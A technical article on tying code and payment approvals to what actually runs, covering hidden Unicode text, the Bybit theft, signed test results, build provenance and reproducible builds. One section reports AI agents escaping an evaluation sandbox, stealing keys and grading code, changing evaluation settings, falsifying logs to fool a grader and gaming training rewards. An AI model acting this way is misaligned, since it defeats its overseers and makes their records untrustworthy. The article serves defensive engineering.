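Plain text has no active content, but it can still mislead. Unicode, the standard for encoding text, includes invisible characters that switch the display between left-to-right text, such as English, and right-to-left text, such as Arabic. In November 2021, Nicholas Boucher and Ross Anderson of the University of Cambridge disclosed that these characters can make an editor or review page show code in a different order from the one the compiler reads, a weakness they called Trojan Source. A reviewer might see a working password check where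 the compiler finds only a comment. Boucher and Anderson also warned that look-alike letters, such as the Latin and Cyrillic "a", can make two different names look the same.

A digest covers invisible characters too, so binding approval to it doesn't help a reviewer who can't see them. GitHub instead began showing a warning on files that contain direction-changing characters, with an option to reveal them, and GitLab and Atlassian made similar changes. In 2025, GitHub added a warning for other kinds of hidden text. This warning is particularly useful for files that contain instructions for AI agents, because a model can read and follow text that a human reviewer can't see.

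Reviewers may learn to ignore such warnings, especially in a project with much legitimate Arabic or Hebrew text. Rejecting the characters automatically is a stronger safeguard. The Rust compiler does this by default for direction-changing characters in comments and strings, so the build fails even if every reviewer misses the warning.

### Files that the diff leaves out

Review pages also hide content to save space. GitHub collapses very large diffs and files that it recognises as generated, and the reviewer has to click to see them. This is usually sensible, because few people would want to scroll through thousands of generated lines. But if a pull request contains 40 lines of new code and 6,000 lines of automatically generated library versions, the approval covers all 6,040 lines, including the collapsed ones.

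A settings file in the repository can mark more files as generated, so SecureReview includes that file in its signed policy. A team on GitHub can require a code owner's approval for any change to the settings file. An automated job can rebuild generated files from their sources and reject the change if the results differ, as the Kubernetes project does, so that reviewers only have to read the sources.

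Binary files, such as images and compiled programs, can't be compared line by line. SLSA's highest source level requires a clear representation of the result. SLSA requires diffs for all plain-text changes but only recommends that platforms help people understand other files, for example by displaying images and by checking and showing the provenance of binaries. Provenance shows how a program was made but not whether it is safe. If a compiled program arrives without provenance, the reviewer has almost nothing to judge, and a team could reasonably refuse it.

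### The Bybit theft

A reviewer can read everything on the page and still approve something else if an attacker controls the page. This happened on 21 February 2025 at Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange, which lost about $1.5 billion. The FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025) attributed the theft to North Korea.

The largest theft in the cryptocurrency industry's history happened when Bybit was moving a large amount of ether, a digital currency, from one account to another. Bybit used software from a company called Safe, set up so that nobody could make a transfer alone. According to *A $1.5 billion hack* (2025), a New York Times report republished by the Oman Observer, chief executive Ben Zhou and two other executives had to sign off on the transfer, which appeared routine. Thirty minutes after Zhou approved it, Bybit's chief financial officer called to tell him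 that all the ether was gone.

Investigators traced the theft to Safe. In a statement published by the Safe Ecosystem Foundation (2025), Safe's team said the attackers had compromised a Safe developer's computer and used it to propose a disguised transaction. The Wilson Center's *The Bybit Heist* explains that the attackers changed the code behind Safe's web page so that it showed Bybit's staff a transfer to the intended destination. The changed code targeted only specific Bybit wallets, so Safe's other customers would have seen nothing wrong. Outside researchers found no vulnerability in Safe's source code, and reading that code would not have revealed what Bybit's staff saw on the page.

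Binding worked as designed at Bybit. The signatures were genuine and covered the transaction that ran. Requiring several signers added little protection because they all relied on the same software to display what they were signing. If an attacker has a 10% chance of controlling any given display, the chance of controlling three independent displays is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. If all three signers share one display, the chance is 10%.

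Zhou had a second display because he signed with a hardware wallet, a small device with its own screen that keeps the signing key away from the computer. Blockworks' *Profiting from disaster* reports that Zhou admitted he didn't fully verify the transaction on that screen.

Doing so would have been difficult. Trail of Bits, a security company, explains in *Implement EIP-7730 today* (2025) that the most important differences were the destination address and one digit for the type of operation, which had changed from 0 to 1. A 0 means an ordinary call to another program, while a 1 means that the other program's code runs with the wallet's own authority, which gave the attackers control. The signers probably saw this digit in a list of technical values, with no explanation of what it meant.

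Even specialists make mistakes with such values. In a later example, the same post gives a maximum payment as a long string of digits, then repeats it with three zeros missing.

### Independent displays since Bybit

Four days after the theft, Trail of Bits' *How Threat Modeling Could Have Prevented the $1.5B Bybit Hack* (2025) recommended a second check on a separate, secure computer. A script on that computer decodes the transaction and calculates its hash, and the signer compares the hash with the one on the hardware wallet. If they match, the wallet is about to sign the transaction that the script decoded, whatever the first computer shows. The signer has to compare the whole hash, because a 256-bit hash is usually written as 64 hexadecimal characters, and someone who looks only at the first four and last four has checked 32 of the 256 bits.

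Safe now advises users to check each transaction on Safe's own page, in a simulator that previews the effects, and on the hardware wallet. Its guide lists ten fields to check on the wallet alone, including the operation type, where Safe warns that a value of 1 is dangerous. Safe's page links to the simulator, but an attacker who controls the page could change that link, so opening the simulator on a separate device gives a more independent check.

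Either procedure would probably have exposed the Bybit transaction. But Trail of Bits estimates that checking a transaction rigorously across multiple devices takes several minutes, which it considers unrealistic for most users. At five minutes each, 20 transactions a day would take an hour and 40 minutes.

A newer approach, clear signing, makes the hardware wallet's screen easier to read. *Clear Signing* (Bruikman, 2026) announced an open standard for it on 12 May 2026, developed by a group that includes wallet makers, security firms and the Ethereum Foundation. Application developers write a short file that wallets use to translate a transaction's technical values into ordinary language. In one of Trail of Bits' examples, four raw numbers become an offer to swap 0.5 ether for at least 800 USDC, digital tokens worth about a dollar each, before a stated date. The wallet generates this text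 from the transaction it is about to sign and shows it on a screen that malware on the signer's computer normally can't alter.

*Clear Signing*, by Ledger, which began the project, says that the method adds a display layer and never modifies the transaction. It can therefore work with existing applications, but the description is not part of the transaction, and an inaccurate one could mislead signers. The standard therefore relies on a public registry, where independent reviewers vouch for descriptions and each wallet has its own set of trusted sources. An attacker would have to get a false description past those reviewers, which should be harder than changing one company's web page unnoticed.

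Code reviewers can get an independent display more easily. A reviewer can download the proposed branch, check that the commit's digest is the one the approval will name, and read the diff in a program on their own computer. A compromised forge then can't show them one version and merge another under the same digest. This is much less useful if the agent that wrote the change can also alter files or programs on that computer.

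### Dynamic linking in European payments

European law has required a trustworthy display and a bound approval for many online payments for years. The rules are in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018). They apply when a payment needs strong customer authentication, meaning at least two kinds of proof, such as possession of a phone and a fingerprint. The authentication produces a code that approves the payment. The payment provider, usually a bank, has to do the following:

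- make the payer aware of the amount and the payee
- tie the code to that amount and that payee
- treat the code as invalid if either changes.

This is called dynamic linking. The regulation also requires providers to protect the information the payer sees from tampering throughout the process, a protection Bybit's signers lacked.

Suppose Maria approves a payment of €400 to a plumber.

| What happens next | Does Maria's code still approve the payment? |
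|---|---|
| The amount changes to €4,000 | No |
| The payee changes | No |
| Someone submits the code again | No, because the provider may accept it only once |
| The message to the plumber changes | Dynamic linking doesn't prevent it |

Dynamic linking is looser for batches of payments, where the code must be specific to the total amount and the payees. If a company approves €3,000 for Ana and €2,000 for Ben, swapping the two amounts changes neither the total nor the payees, so the code would still be valid under a literal reading of the rule.

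The regulation also doesn't say how to identify the payee. According to the European Banking Authority, a provider can use an IBAN, the international format for bank account numbers. An IBAN is precise, but a payer who sees only the number may not recognise whose account it is. Bybit's signers had a similar problem because their devices showed the right information in a form they could not easily judge.

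Providers can skip strong authentication for payees on a list the payer has approved, for repeat payments of the same amount to the same payee, and for online payments of up to €30, within limits on their number or total value. Fewer requests should make payers more likely to read the ones they get, but the exempt payments have no bound approval.

The EU is replacing the wider payment law behind these rules. Berryman (2026) reports in *Two EU sites, two clocks* that the Council, which represents the member states' governments, voted 27 to 0 on 29 October to adopt its position on the new law.

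Dynamic linking suits payments because the amount and payee are most of what a payer needs to check, and both fit on a phone screen. Code has no equivalent pair of fields, and a reviewer can't know which changed lines matter without reading them all.

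## Protecting the test results and logs behind an approval

Reviewers who can't read every line of a change often rely on evidence about it, such as passing tests, logs, benchmark scores and screenshots. Suppose an agent rewrites a shop's refund code, and the review page shows 400 passing tests and a screenshot of a correct refund. A busy reviewer may approve the change mainly because of the tests and the screenshot. The approval includes the code's digest, which doesn't cover the test results or the screenshot.

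| What the AI changes | Does the commit's digest change? |
|---|---|
| A test in the branch | Yes, and the edit appears in the diff |
| Test settings kept outside the repository, such as the score needed to pass | No |
| The stored result or log, after the run | No |
| A screenshot attached to the pull request | No |

A reviewer might notice the first change. After any of the others, the approval still matches the code, and the review page may look normal.

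According to GitHub's *About protected branches*, any person or program with write access to a repository can set the result of a status check, the mark on a pull request that shows whether a test passed. An agent with write access could therefore mark its own test as passed. Administrators can prevent this by accepting a required check only from one named app.

### Agents that altered records

AI agents have already interfered with evidence in a developer's tests. In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well its models could exploit security flaws, with some safeguards turned off. The agents escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, and into OpenAI's research systems. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #195*, quotes OpenAI's account of events on 19 July, when five agents built on other agents' work to run commands on OpenAI's research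 computers, change evaluation settings and retrieve private grading code. Anyone who approves a model's release based on a test score needs to know who could have changed the test's settings.

Agents also falsified logs. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), which covers the period up to 13 July, reports that at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts contained falsified records showing a different command from the one the agent had run. Two of the investigators work at METR, which evaluates AI models independently, and the third is chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

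All the falsified entries the investigators found were small, obvious trials. Agents also edited logs they could reach, but OpenAI's transcripts came from a different source. The investigators saw no successful edit to a transcript after the event, though they could not rule one out. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, although it was one of the two models involved in the attack, and they acknowledged that it might have misled them.

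OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors receive. That is hard to reconcile with the 96 transcripts, unless OpenAI meant a different set of logs or only later edits.

The agents mostly wanted to fool an automated grader that they believed would read their transcripts for signs of cheating. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the grader never made that check. Wijk and colleagues found that agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive people, though one of the most severe examples was a malicious pull request with a misleading description. A reviewer who relies on the same logs as the grader can be misled even if the agent only meant to fool the grader.

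Impossible tasks were a large part of the cause. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their unauthorised message board were among those 198. A software team could create similar pressure by telling an agent to keep working until a broken test passes.

OpenAI found that normal safeguards, in the form of ChatGPT's production setup and instructions, could reduce the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure in this test more than a hundredfold. But an agent also falsified a record in an ordinary training task. It had to publish a post showing a particular update time, and it had no tool for setting the time. It took control of the machine and changed the time anyway, and the training process rewarded it.

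### Running the tests somewhere else

The published remedy is to run the tests on a system the author can't control and to bind the result to the commit:

1. Someone other than the author chooses the tests and keeps their definitions where the author can't edit them.
2. A separate machine, the runner, downloads the exact commit under review and confirms its digest.
3. The runner runs the tests.
4. A signing service records the outcome together with the commit's digest and signs the record.
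5. Before the merge, the verifier checks the signature and compares the digest in the record with that of the commit about to go through.

in-toto, an open-source framework for attestations, publishes a standard format for the record in step 4, called a test-result attestation. For the refund change, it might contain:

| Field | What it records | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | The artifact tested, with its digest | The commit with the new refund code |
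| `result` | The overall outcome | Passed |
| `configuration` | The settings used for the run | The test definition file and its digest |
| `url` | Where to find more about the run | The runner's log page |
| `passedTests`, `warnedTests`, `failedTests` | The names of the tests with each outcome | 400 passed, none in the other lists |

If the agent pushes another commit after the tests pass, the verifier rejects the old result and the tests have to run again.

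The signature covers the address of the log page but not the page's contents. Someone who can edit that page could still mislead a reviewer who reads the log there, even though the signed result is correct.

A pass also means only that every test in the run passed. If one of the 400 tests fails and the agent deletes it, the next run will produce a valid "passed" result with 399 tests. A verifier can detect the missing test name only if it has a list of the 400 expected names. Similarly, the `configuration` field helps only if the verifier compares it with a version the team has approved.

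Step 1 is hard to follow completely because a new feature needs new tests, and the agent that writes the feature often writes the tests too. Tests outside the agent's reach can still protect existing behaviour, such as a €100 limit on refunds. Reviewers have to read the agent's tests as part of the change, because a test that expects the wrong answer will pass when the code is wrong.

The format still seems to be at an early stage. Documentation from Xygeni, a software security company, lists it as version 0.1.

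### Keeping the signing key away from the tests

To test a change, the runner has to run the author's code. If the signing key is on the same machine, that code may be able to use the key to sign a false result.

SLSA addresses the same problem for builds, which also run code that the platform's operator didn't write. At Build Level 2, the build platform signs the provenance, its record of how it made a program. Level 3 also requires that user-defined build steps have no access to the signing key, so the platform keeps the key in a separate system that only its control software can use. The platform must also prevent one build from influencing another, including through a shared cache. A test runner designed in the same way would protect its results.

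The OpenAI incident shows why both rules matter. The agents' test environments got their software packages from a shared service called Artifactory. Agents obtained that service's signing key and created administrator credentials that the service accepted. On 19 July, agents in a separate run found the key in material that earlier agents had left behind and regained administrator access. After a key leaks, a team has to replace it and distrust anything signed with it since.

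Agents also replaced a trusted container image (a program packaged with everything it needs to run) in the service's cache. A test machine that later requested the image by name could have received the agents' version, although OpenAI found no evidence that any did. A test machine that requests an image by its digest, a hash of the image's contents, can detect such a substitution.

SLSA recommends trusting as few platforms as possible. An engineer examines a platform thoroughly once, and software then checks the signature on everything the platform produces. This takes much less work than examining every result by hand, but a single flaw in a shared runner could make every team's results unreliable. After the incident, OpenAI recommended several independent controls for each security objective, assuming that agents may attack the controls.

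A signed test result can be misleading even when the signing key is well protected. In one training task, OpenAI asked an agent to recreate a software library without seeing the original. The agent got access to the original and copied it, so its submission matched perfectly and earned a reward. A signed result would have recorded the match correctly, but the match was no evidence that the agent could write the library. The runner must therefore keep both reference answers and keys away from the code it tests.

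### Permission to run the tests

Automated tests on GitHub usually run as workflows. GitHub treats the Copilot coding agent like an outside contributor to an open-source project, so by default, each time the agent opens a pull request or pushes changes, someone has to click "Approve and run workflows" before the workflows will run.

The person approving a test run has to decide before there are any test results. They mainly need to judge whether the change could misuse the workflow's permissions, for instance by editing the workflow itself. Letting the tests run is separate from deciding whether the code is good enough to merge, and it shouldn't count as a review.

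Waiting for this click slows the agent down. If the agent opens a pull request and then pushes five fixes, a person may have to give permission six times to get every version tested.

Using the March 2026 setting to skip this step seems reasonable if the workflows hold no secrets and can't change anything outside the test. It is much riskier if a workflow can publish software or use a signing key, because the agent's code could do either before anyone reviews it. Teams that want fast feedback could run ordinary tests automatically and keep the signing key on a separate runner.

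### Recording what the approver saw

After an accident, an investigator may want to know what the reviewer saw when approving. An ordinary approval doesn't record this, and someone may have edited the description or log since.

Bernstein, a tool for coordinating AI agents, creates such a record when an agent's action needs human permission. Bernstein's *Approval cards v2* describes a card whose contents all go into one SHA-256 hash. For an agent that wants to delete 2,000 inactive customer accounts, the card might contain:

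| Part of the card | Example |
|---|---|
| Action | The name of the deletion tool and a digest of its inputs |
| The agent's stated reason | "Remove accounts unused for five years" |
| Impact | A high risk score, and the automatic checks that raised a warning |
| How to undo it | Marked as irreversible |
| Deadline | 15:00 today |

The approver's decision must include the card's hash. Bernstein rejects the decision if the hash matches no card it has issued or if the deadline has passed, and it logs the rejection. It checks the deadline against its own clock, so an old "approve" button in a chat window stops working even if it is still visible. An auditor can later reconstruct the card from the log and check the hash without connecting to the running system.

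The card preserves the agent's reason even if it was false. If the 2,000 accounts turn out to have been active, the record will show that the agent misinformed the approver. It will also show if the approver went ahead despite a warning on the card. This gives the team much better information about what to fix than an approval that records only a name and a time.

The hash covers what Bernstein sent to the approver's chat program, which may differ from what appeared on the screen. If an attacker altered the chat program, as attackers altered the web page in the Bybit theft, the card would still pass every check. Bernstein also protects its log with a keyed hash, which requires a secret key to compute. Anyone who has the key can rewrite the log and recompute the hashes, so the agent must not be able to read the key.

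### A false record with a valid hash

A hash shows that a record hasn't changed since it was hashed, but not that the record was accurate at that point. Suppose a test fails at 10:00, an agent changes the log to show a pass at 10:05, and the logging system hashes the log at 10:10. Every later check will confirm that the log hasn't changed since 10:10, even though it shows a pass for a test that failed.

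Keeping the hashes beyond the agents' reach solves only part of this problem. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (Brömme, 2026) proposes but does not test a design that stores hashes of agents' messages, actions and approvals in an external record, such as a blockchain (a ledger that many computers maintain jointly). An agent that later altered a log could not also alter the stored hash. But Brömme points out that a compromised logging system could discard the real message and submit a harmless substitute. The hashes also cannot be used to check events that the system never captures.

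To limit costs, Brömme suggests storing the hashes of routine records in batches and handling important events, such as human approvals, immediately. If a system hashes its records only when it processes an hourly batch, an agent has up to an hour to alter a record before it is hashed. An append-only log has the same weakness, since it protects entries only after they reach it.

Hashing the 96 falsified transcripts from the OpenAI incident would have preserved the false entries along with the true ones, and hashing Bashi's change log would have preserved its false test results.

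Brömme's suggested safeguards include signing records where they originate, separating duties and monitoring the logging system independently. For test results, a team can also run the same tests on the same commit on another machine. If a test recorded as passed fails on the second machine, something is wrong with the code, the test or one of the machines, although some tests fail intermittently for harmless reasons and need several runs before a disagreement is informative.

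## From approved source to running program

Reviewers read source code, but a computer runs a program built from it. Suppose two engineers approve a commit that keeps a shop's refund limit at €100 and has a digest beginning 5d20. The build turns the commit into a program whose digest begins e81f. Nobody can tell from the two digests whether the program came from that commit, so the approval doesn't yet extend to the program that runs.

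SLSA lists attacks that exploited this gap. At SolarWinds, which makes network-management software, attackers planted code on the build platform to add malicious behaviour during each build. At Codecov, a code-testing company, an attacker used leaked credentials to upload a malicious file to where customers downloaded its software. Another attacker published a version of the browser extension The Great Suspender that didn't come from its official source. Reviewing the official source would not have revealed any of these changes.

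### From commit to deployment

A deployment check can connect the approval to the program that starts:

1. Reviewers approve commit 5d20.
2. The build platform downloads that commit, builds the program and computes its digest, e81f.
3. The platform signs build provenance, which records that e81f came from 5d20.
4. Someone asks the production system to run e81f.
5. The deployment check computes the digest of the program it has received, verifies the provenance and confirms that 5d20 has the required approvals. It starts the program only if everything matches.

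If an agent replaces the program after the build, the check rejects the replacement because its digest is not e81f. If an agent builds a commit that nobody reviewed, the check rejects that program too, because its provenance, even if genuine, names a commit without approvals.

The request in step 4 should use the digest, not a movable name such as `refunds:latest`. As an example of these checks within one company, SLSA cites Google's Binary Authorization for Borg, which controls what may run on Google's internal computing clusters.

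The program's digest doesn't cover settings supplied at startup. If the refund limit is in a separate configuration file, an agent could raise the limit to €1,000 and the program's digest would still be e81f, so that file needs its own approval. The deployment check also needs a list of the versions the team has withdrawn, because their provenance and approvals remain valid.

### What build provenance contains

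SLSA's recommended format for build provenance has these main fields:

| Field | What it records | Example |
|---|---|---|
| `subject` | The output and its digest | The refund program, e81f |
| `buildType` | The kind of build, which determines how to read the other fields | A GitHub workflow |
| `externalParameters` | Choices made by whoever requested the build | The repository, branch and build file |
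| `internalParameters` | Choices made by the platform | The type of machine |
| `resolvedDependencies` | What the build fetched, with digests where available | Commit 5d20 and a compiler |
| `builder` | The platform responsible for the build | The company's build service |
| `metadata` | Details of this run | Its identifier, start time and finish time |

A verifier first checks the signature and whether it trusts that platform. It then checks that the program's digest matches the `subject` and that the other fields match what the team expects. The external parameters need particular care because an agent that can start builds may be able to choose them. For example, a build option might turn off the password check in a program built from good source. Under SLSA, verifiers should therefore reject external parameters they don't recognise.

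The list of dependencies in the provenance may be incomplete, even at SLSA's highest build level. For example, the build may download a library that the platform doesn't record.

### SLSA's build levels

The levels describe how hard it is to falsify the provenance:

| Build level | What it requires | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Provenance exists | Someone can easily forge it, though it helps catch mistakes such as building the wrong commit |
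| 2 | A hosted platform runs the build and signs the provenance | Code running in the build may be able to reach the signing key |
| 3 | The platform also isolates builds from each other and from the signing key | The platform or its administrators can still falsify the result |

Even at Level 3, an attacker who controls the platform, as at SolarWinds, could build a malicious program and sign a record that falsely lists 5d20 as the program's source.

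A level also applies only to the program, not to the libraries inside it, so a Level 3 program can contain a library with no provenance.

Building a program inside a protected area of a processor can reduce the need to trust the platform's operator. Kettle, a system by André Arko and Amean Asad, works this way (Reproducible Builds, 2026). The processor signs a report containing the digest of the provenance, and the signature depends on the chip manufacturer's keys instead of the operator's. The verifier then has to trust the manufacturer and the protection its chips provide. Rebuilding the program elsewhere avoids relying on any single builder.

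### Why the same source can give different programs

A build is reproducible only if everyone who repeats it uses the same source, build environment and instructions. Many ordinary builds still vary, for harmless reasons. The slide on common causes in *reproduce.debian.net* (Levsen, 2026), a talk about rebuilding Debian, lists "timestamps" six times before build paths.

| Cause | How two builds come to differ | Usual remedy |
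|---|---|---|
| Timestamps | Each program contains the time of its build | Use a fixed time, such as that of the last source change |
| File order | One computer lists `a.c` before `b.c` and another does the reverse | Sort the files first |
| Paths | One program contains `/home/alice/project` and the other `/home/bob/project` | Remove the path or replace it with a standard one |
| Locale | Computers set to different languages sort or encode text differently | Choose one locale for every build |
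| File ownership | An archive records each builder's user number and permissions | Write fixed values |
| Parallel work | Parts of the build finish in a different order | Combine them in a fixed order |

The Reproducible Builds project promotes a standard setting, `SOURCE_DATE_EPOCH`, that gives build tools a fixed time to use instead of the current one. It also provides disorderfs, which shuffles the order of files to expose builds that depend on it, and diffoscope, which unpacks two outputs and shows where they differ.

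Developers have to remove every source of variation before the digests will match. Developers of the Go programming language eliminated ten such sources. According to *reproducible builds in language package managers* (2026), Go's own build tools have come out identical since version 1.21 in August 2023, no matter which computer builds them.

### When one rebuilder disagrees

Suppose a university, a software company and a volunteer each rebuild commit 5d20 and publish a signed digest.

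| Builder | Digest of the program |
|---|---|
| Official build platform | e81f |
| University | e81f |
| Company | e81f |
| Volunteer | 30b7 |

A deployment check that requires two matching rebuilds would admit e81f. Requiring all three to match would be safer, but it would stop this release and let any rebuilder delay an urgent fix. Either way, someone should run diffoscope on the two versions.

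If the only difference is a folder name, the volunteer can correct the path and rebuild. If the refund function differs, the volunteer's computer may be faulty or compromised, but the other three may be too, for instance because they all downloaded the same altered compiler. The majority result is good evidence only if the builders are independent. If one agent administers both the university's and the company's machines, their matching digests count as only one report.

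A disagreement of this kind arose in May 2026 over grep, a common text-search program. The rebuilder run by Arch Linux, another Linux distribution, reported the package as reproducible, but a user's own rebuilder did not. The results differed because the build downloaded translations from a remote server, so its inputs could change between builds. The user suggested periodically rebuilding even packages that had already passed.

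*Lila* (Malka and Engelen, 2026) presents a system for collecting many rebuilders' results for Nix, a package manager that records each build's exact inputs. Each builder's computer signs the digests of the build instructions and the output and sends them to a server for comparison. The system had collected more than 150,000 reports at the time of writing. It relies on one server, which could selectively omit reports.

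Most people never see such comparisons. Levsen counted five or six rebuilding services for Debian and called for more, asking the audience, "do you really want to put all your trust in me???" Debian users can run a tool that lists which of their installed packages have failed. On Levsen's example system, 60 of 2,268 had.

### How many packages are reproducible

The latest large measurements are encouraging for curated collections of software:

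| Collection | Date | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debian testing, for ordinary 64-bit PCs | 9 May 2026 | Rebuild the packages Debian distributes, using its records of the build environment | 97.2% identical |
| Nixpkgs, the Nix package collection | Snapshot of 27 December 2024, rebuilt in 2025 | Rebuild each package and compare it with the official copy | 93.2% identical |
| F-Droid, a store for open-source Android apps | Versions published from September 2018 to February 2026 | Rebuild 18,904 app versions that had previously passed | 83% could be rebuilt, and 94% of those were identical |

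The Debian figure comes from Levsen. A separate stress test by Reproducible Builds, which deliberately varies the build conditions, gives 95.4% for Debian testing. The stress test helps find bugs, but only rebuilding the packages Debian distributes can reveal a compromised build machine. The rate also differs within Debian. It was 82.7% for security updates to the stable release, although that group contains far fewer packages.

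The Nixpkgs figure comes from *A Decade of Software Reproducibility in the Nix Package Ecosystem* by Malka, Zacchiroli and Zimmermann (2026). They rebuilt 29 snapshots and found that the rate had risen from 35% in 2015. In the latest snapshot, 70% of the failing packages were for Haskell, a programming language whose compiler doesn't always produce the same output. A fix exists but is off by default because it slows compilation slightly.

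A high reproducibility rate can also drop suddenly. In June 2020, a change to pip, Python's package installer, cut the share of reproducible Python packages in Nixpkgs from 96% to 6%. The share was back at 96% in the next snapshot. A deployment check that refused every unreproducible program would have blocked nearly all of these packages, and administrators would probably have turned it off.

In *Understanding Build Reproducibility in the F-Droid Ecosystem* (2026), Nanni, Malka and colleagues found that about 78% of the app versions that had once passed a reproducibility check could be rebuilt and matched again. Missing dependencies caused 76% of the failures to rebuild. A team that may need to investigate an old release should therefore keep the release's compiler and libraries as well as its source.

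Packages that developers publish individually do much worse. In *No Snake Oil* (2026), Dietrich, Sun and colleagues studied 12,180 popular releases from PyPI, Python's public package registry. Two automated rebuilding tools matched the published files exactly in only 15.4% and 19.1% of rebuilds. The researchers' tool ignores differences that its rules classify as harmless, and accepted 60.2% and 78.9% of the rebuilds made from equivalent source. Far more packages can be checked this way, but the verifier has to trust those rules, and a deployment check that only compares digests would still reject the rebuilt file.

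Some distributions have started to require reproducibility. Since 9 May 2026, Debian has blocked new packages from its testing version if nobody can reproduce them, along with existing packages that are no longer reproducible (Gevers, 2026, *bits from the release team*). Maintainers can ask for exceptions, and older packages that have never been reproducible can stay for now. SUSE, which sells a version of Linux to businesses, had already made reproducible builds an official goal for version 16 of its server system (Wiedemann, 2025, *SUSE r-b*).

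### The xz backdoor

Rebuilding can confirm that a program was built from particular source code, but that code may be malicious. In 2024, a Microsoft engineer found a backdoor in xz, a compression tool included in most Linux distributions, after noticing that remote logins were unusually slow. The person responsible had spent about three years becoming a trusted maintainer of the project.

Malka and Engelen describe the backdoor as being in the release archives and not in the public Git repository. That is true of the altered build script that activated it, but the harmful code itself was also in the repository, disguised as binary test files. Distributions normally built from the archives, so anyone who read only the repository's scripts would have missed the altered one.

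| Check | What it would have found |
|---|---|
| Several people rebuild from the release archive | Nothing, because they all get the same backdoored library |
| Someone compares the archive with the repository | A build script that doesn't match |
| Someone builds from the repository and compares the libraries | A different library, provided that xz otherwise builds reproducibly |

If the maintainer had put the altered script in the repository too, all three checks would have passed. Only someone who understood the script, or noticed what the library did, could then have caught the backdoor.

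Comparing archives with repositories is hard because archives often contain generated files that the repository lacks, and it can be unclear which commit to compare. Li, Jiang and colleagues studied 2,984 Python packages, in work that appears in the July 2026 report from Reproducible Builds. Version tags seemed to identify the right commit for 85% of the packages, but auditing the rest would have meant examining more than 10.3 million commits. Their tool, VCAligner, matches the files' contents instead, which reduced the number of commits to examine to under 65,000.

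AI-written code is safest to build from the exact commit that people approved. An archive that an agent prepares afterwards is a new artifact, and the approval doesn't cover it.

### Compilers that hide changes

A build can add malicious code even when none of the source code is malicious. In his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Ken Thompson described a compiler that adds a backdoor when it compiles the login program, and inserts the code for both tricks when it compiles a new copy of itself. Even after someone deletes that code from the compiler's source, every later compiler built with the old one will still contain it.

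Independent rebuilders won't notice a compromised compiler if they all use its descendants, because their programs will match. The Nixpkgs study has this limitation because Malka and colleagues took each package's build environment, including the compiler, from Nix's official store of prebuilt programs. Their rebuilds would have repeated anything a compromised compiler added.

David A. Wheeler's answer, diverse double-compiling, uses a second compiler to test the suspect one:

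1. Compile the suspect compiler's source with the second compiler. The result, X, will have different bytes from the suspect compiler but should behave as the source says.
2. Use X to compile the same source again. Call the result Y.
3. Compare Y with what the suspect compiler produces from that source.

If neither compiler adds hidden code and the build is reproducible, the last two programs will be identical, because two compilers that behave the same way have translated the same source. If the suspect compiler does add hidden code, Y will lack it and the digests will differ. The second compiler can be slow or have unrelated faults, as long as it doesn't add the same hidden code. In a 2009 dissertation, Wheeler applied the method to GCC, a major C compiler, and used it to detect a deliberately corrupted Lisp compiler.

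Bootstrappable builds reduce the amount of precompiled software that people have to trust. They start with a program small enough for a person to check by hand, use it to build a slightly more capable one, and continue until they have a modern compiler. In 2023, developers of Guix, a package manager similar to Nix, announced a chain that starts with a 357-byte program. The process still requires trusting an existing operating system and some helper programs.

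Matching results from separate build systems also help rule out hidden changes. *Matching Hashes* (0xB10C, 2026) reports that a developer used Nix to build version 31.0 of Bitcoin Core, the main software for running the Bitcoin network, and got exactly the same program as the official Guix build. A hidden change would have had to affect both systems in the same way. But this took a three-year side project, which suggests few teams will do it for ordinary software.

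A more common risk arises when agents maintain the machine images a company uses for its builds. One altered compiler in a shared image could affect every program built with it, even if people carefully reviewed the program's source. The image therefore needs its own digest and approval.

### Dependencies and lock files

Most programs include libraries that other people wrote. A lock file lists the exact version of each library and of the libraries it depends on, usually with a digest of each download. The package manager checks each download against its digest and stops if they don't match. Nix does something similar for source code. Its recipe for htop, a system monitor, includes the SHA-256 digest of the source it downloads.

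The lock file is part of the Git tree, so an approval tied to the tree also covers the libraries' digests. If someone replaces version 2.4 of a payment library on the registry, the next build will fail. This protection depends on the build following the lock file strictly. Some package managers update the file during an ordinary installation and have a separate strict mode for builds.

Lock files don't show whether a library was safe when someone added it. If an agent updates the payment library to a malicious version 2.5, it will also record that version's correct digest, and every later download will match. Reviewers may see only a changed line or two, or nothing if the review page collapses the lock file. Provenance can help. In the attack on event-stream, a JavaScript library, the attacker published a malicious version of one of its dependencies without changing that dependency's source.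 According to SLSA, provenance would have shown the mismatch between the published package and its source.

Build tools need the same protection as libraries. GitHub workflows often use ready-made steps called actions, which they can reference by a version tag or a commit digest. In March 2025, an attacker with write access to `tj-actions/changed-files`, an action used in more than 23,000 repositories, moved its version tags to a malicious commit. The new code copied passwords and other secrets into the workflows' logs, which anyone could read on public repositories.

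| How the workflow named the action | What ran after the attacker moved the tags |
|---|---|
| By version tag | The malicious code |
| By the full digest of an earlier commit | The same code as before |

The workflow files hadn't changed in either case, so an approval tied to their digests would still have been valid. That approval would have protected the workflow only where the file named a digest.

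Pinning to a digest has limits. A team that updated its pin during the attack could have pinned the malicious commit, and a pinned action can call another action by tag. Investigators think the attacker reached tj-actions through another action that one of the project's workflows requested by tag. Since August 2025, GitHub has let administrators require full commit digests for actions.

### Model weights and training runs

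Developers already apply some of these methods to AI models. A model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, are stored in ordinary files, so anyone can hash them. OpenSSF's model-signing project, which released version 1.0 in April 2025, signs a list of digests covering every file in a model. A deployment check can then reject weights that differ from the ones a company tested and approved. In 2023, Google's security team proposed using SLSA provenance to record how developers made a model.

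Reproducing the weights from the training data and code is much harder. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can affect the result. In standard double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Training splits a huge number of these additions across many processors, which may finish in a different order each time. Small differences can grow over later steps, so two runs may end with different weights.

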